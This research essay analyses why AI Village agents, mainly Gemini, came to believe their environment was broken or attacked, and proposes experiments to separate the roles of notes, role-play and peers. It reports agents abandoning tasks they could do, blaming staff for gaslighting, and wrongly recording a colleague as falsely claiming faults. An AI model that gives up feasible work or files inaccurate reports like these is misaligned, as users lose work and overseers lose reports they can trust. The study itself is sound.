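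The other agents seem to have explained it the same way in June 2026. In a message that AI Digest reproduces, one told Gemini that its phrase about the unbroken watch was keeping it "tethered to a story that isn't paying you back". Gemini has since taken on other roles, and its November notes introduce it as "a writer who has transitioned into an engineering role". Its tone changed with each role, but so did its work, so the calmer tone may have come from an easier task.

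Playing a role also can't explain how the role began. When Shah removed the role by rewriting Gemma 3's frustrated replies in a neutral tone, the model soon took it up again after further rejections.

### The influence of peers

Peers could matter in two ways, since Gemini may have worn down the other agents and they may have encouraged Gemini.

Most of the published claims are about Gemini's effect on the other agents. Kozobarich and Horwitz report that the Claude models, usually the steadiest in the Village, began to show "a form of learned helplessness". They stopped attempting tasks they could have done because the two Geminis had persuaded them that the environment was broken. At one point the agents convinced themselves that the staff hadn't spoken to them in two months. Kozobarich and Horwitz watched a great deal of this, but they don't date the episodes or say how often the Claudes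 gave up when no Gemini had complained.

Kozobarich argues that agreement among agents in the Village starts to feel like evidence, and compares this with an experiment on the "Mandela effect", in which many people share a false memory. Researchers exposed agents to group discussions where other agents gave persuasive but false evidence about checkable facts, and the exposed agents later adopted the false claims as memories. In another study that Kozobarich describes, two agents correctly rejected a suspicious request. They treated their agreement as a double check, although both had relied on the same identity signal, which might have been compromised.

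One apparent case of shared delusion in the Village was only partly a delusion. In 2025 the agents were planning a worldwide scavenger hunt and lost a document that o3 had made for it. Staff couldn't find the document either and thought the agents had imagined it, and the agents wrongly concluded that the staff were gaslighting them. Kozobarich describes what is apparently the same incident as a group hallucination, but according to Tekofsky, the document existed and o3 had forgotten to name it.

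The agents have also made the opposite mistake and disbelieved a real fault. During the sabotage game, they voted out the Claude Opus 4.5 that ran in a different scaffold after it had a technical failure. A staff member confirmed the next day that the failure was real. The agents let their vote stand, and one recorded in its memory that their colleague had been "falsely claiming platform issues".

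Agents can also behave alike without having influenced one another. On 25 May 2026, the staff asked agents to improve their memories, and agents in two separate chat rooms came up with nearly identical designs, in which a short set of notes points to a larger archive. If models given the same instructions can independently arrive at the same design, they can probably also independently conclude that a badly designed website is broken.

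The other agents' company alone doesn't seem to have affected Gemini much, for better or worse. On 25 May, Gemini shared a room with most of them and was already reporting a "Filesystem Write Revocation attack". They talked it out of its adversary theory four weeks later, after the staff asked them to help.

### A worked example

Some arithmetic shows how an agent could reach a wild conclusion by fairly ordinary steps. The numbers are illustrative, since no one has measured them, and a language model doesn't literally do this calculation.

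Suppose an agent gives a 5% chance to "the environment is broken". It expects an action to fail 80% of the time if that is true and 20% of the time if the environment is sound. The simplest way to update is with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

*new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if broken ÷ chance of the evidence if sound)*

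A 5% belief means odds of 5 to 95, or 0.053. Each failure multiplies the odds by 80 ÷ 20 = 4.

| Evidence | Odds multiplied by | New odds | Belief that the environment is broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 0.053 | 5% |
| Three failures | 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 | 3.37 | 77% |
| Two peers repeat the claim | 4 × 4 = 16 | 53.9 | 98% |
| A network test succeeds | 2 ÷ 98 = 0.0204 | 1.10 | 52% |
| Another network test succeeds | 0.0204 | 0.022 | 2% |

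The jump to 77% depends almost entirely on how accurately the agent thinks it clicks. If it knew that its misclicks make 70% of actions fail even in a working environment, each failure would multiply the odds by only 80 ÷ 70, or about 1.14. The same three failures would then raise its belief from 5% to about 7%.

The agent makes an outright mistake when it counts its peers' messages as two more independent failures. The peers have only repeated what it told them, so its belief should stay at 77%, but it rises to 98% and becomes harder to shift. One successful network test would have lowered the belief from 77% to about 6%, but at 98% the same test leaves the agent undecided.

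The example leaves out the agent's notes, which can undo the whole correction. If the agent writes down the failures and its conclusion but not the tests, the next session starts from something like 98% again. Even if it records the tests and the next session starts at 2%, three more failures bring the estimate back up to 59% if the agent still thinks it rarely misclicks. This is roughly what happened after June 2026, when Gemini kept its retraction and went on finding bugs.

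Agents' notes also tend to include failed clicks and omit successful ones. Suppose an agent knows that 70% of its clicks fail even in a sound environment, and it finds 37 errors in its notes. If it updates on those errors alone, its belief that the environment is broken rises from 5% to 88%. In a sound environment, 37 failures would come with about 16 successes, and counting those too would lower the belief to about 1%. So an agent that judges its own accuracy realistically could still wrongly blame the environment if it relies on a list of its failures.

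The calculation also treats every failure as separate evidence, but three clicks on the same wrong spot are closer to one piece of evidence, which would raise the belief to only 17%. And it treats the whole environment as one thing, although a network test doesn't show whether a button works. Gemini could believe, without contradiction, that nobody was blocking its network and that the website's buttons were broken.

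This calculation doesn't involve mood. It could explain why an agent reports an adversary, but not why the agent calls its report a manifesto.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

Researchers could settle much of this by giving many copies of one model the same task, such as putting a T-shirt on sale in a test shop, and varying what each copy remembers and who else is in the chat. The shop should work properly except for a few faults that the researchers plant and record, because without real faults, an agent that blamed itself for everything would get a perfect score.

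Some copies would start with the old Village notes and others with a blank file. A third group would get the old notes rewritten in flat language, with every recorded failure kept, to separate the effect of the role from that of the expectation. Each copy would work alone, among calm peers or among despairing ones. The despairing peers should report exactly the same faults as the calm ones, so that the experiment can distinguish the spread of mood from the spread of belief. Testing for a disposition would require repeating all nine conditions with a model from another company, ideally after matching the two models for how often they misclick.

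If the notes matter most, copies with the old notes should blame the shop more often, whichever version they get. If the role matters more, the flat version should make them calmer. If peers are the main cause, even copies with blank notes should start to despair when their peers do. The causes may also combine. Gemini might do badly with its own notes but stay fairly calm with blank ones, while a Claude might be little affected by Gemini's notes. In that case, the problem would depend on both the model and the notes.

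Researchers would need many runs, because a single copy of a model may show distress by chance. To have an 80% chance of telling a 10% rate of distress from a 30% rate, they would need about 60 runs in each condition. At the Village's costs in June 2026, very roughly $8 per agent per hour, 60 ten-hour runs would cost about $5,000. Testing all nine conditions with two models would cost more than $80,000, or about eight months of the Village's budget at the time. Replaying recorded messages in place of live peers would cost less, but recorded peers can't reply or offer to run a test.

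Parts of this experiment already exist.

| Comparison | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Different models, alone and without notes | Rejection tests by Soligo and colleagues | Tests in which the model could blame its computer |
| Same model and evidence, different notes | Nakayashiki, on choosing a tool | Any measure of distress, and notes rewritten over months |
| Same model, calm or frustrated history | Two small studies of Gemma | Gemini, and histories longer than one conversation |
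| Two copies of one model with separate notes | Claude Opus 4.5 in the Village, for four months | A comparison of mood, and a second Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| With or without contact | Durupinar on panic, Vaid on cheating, the Village's repeated games contest | Distress in agents without built-in moods |
| Gemini's notes in another model | Possibly the Village since 1 December | A deliberate test with more than one run |
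| Months of notes without peers | Nothing published | The whole comparison |

Researchers could also use the Village's logs for an easier but partial test of peer influence. When a company releases a better model, its old one presumably moves from #best to #rest, Gemini 2.5 Pro's usual room, with the same abilities and notes. Researchers could check whether the old model's bug reports increase after the move, and whether they fall again when the staff rearrange the rooms. Because its tasks also change from week to week, they would need to compare it with agents that did not move.
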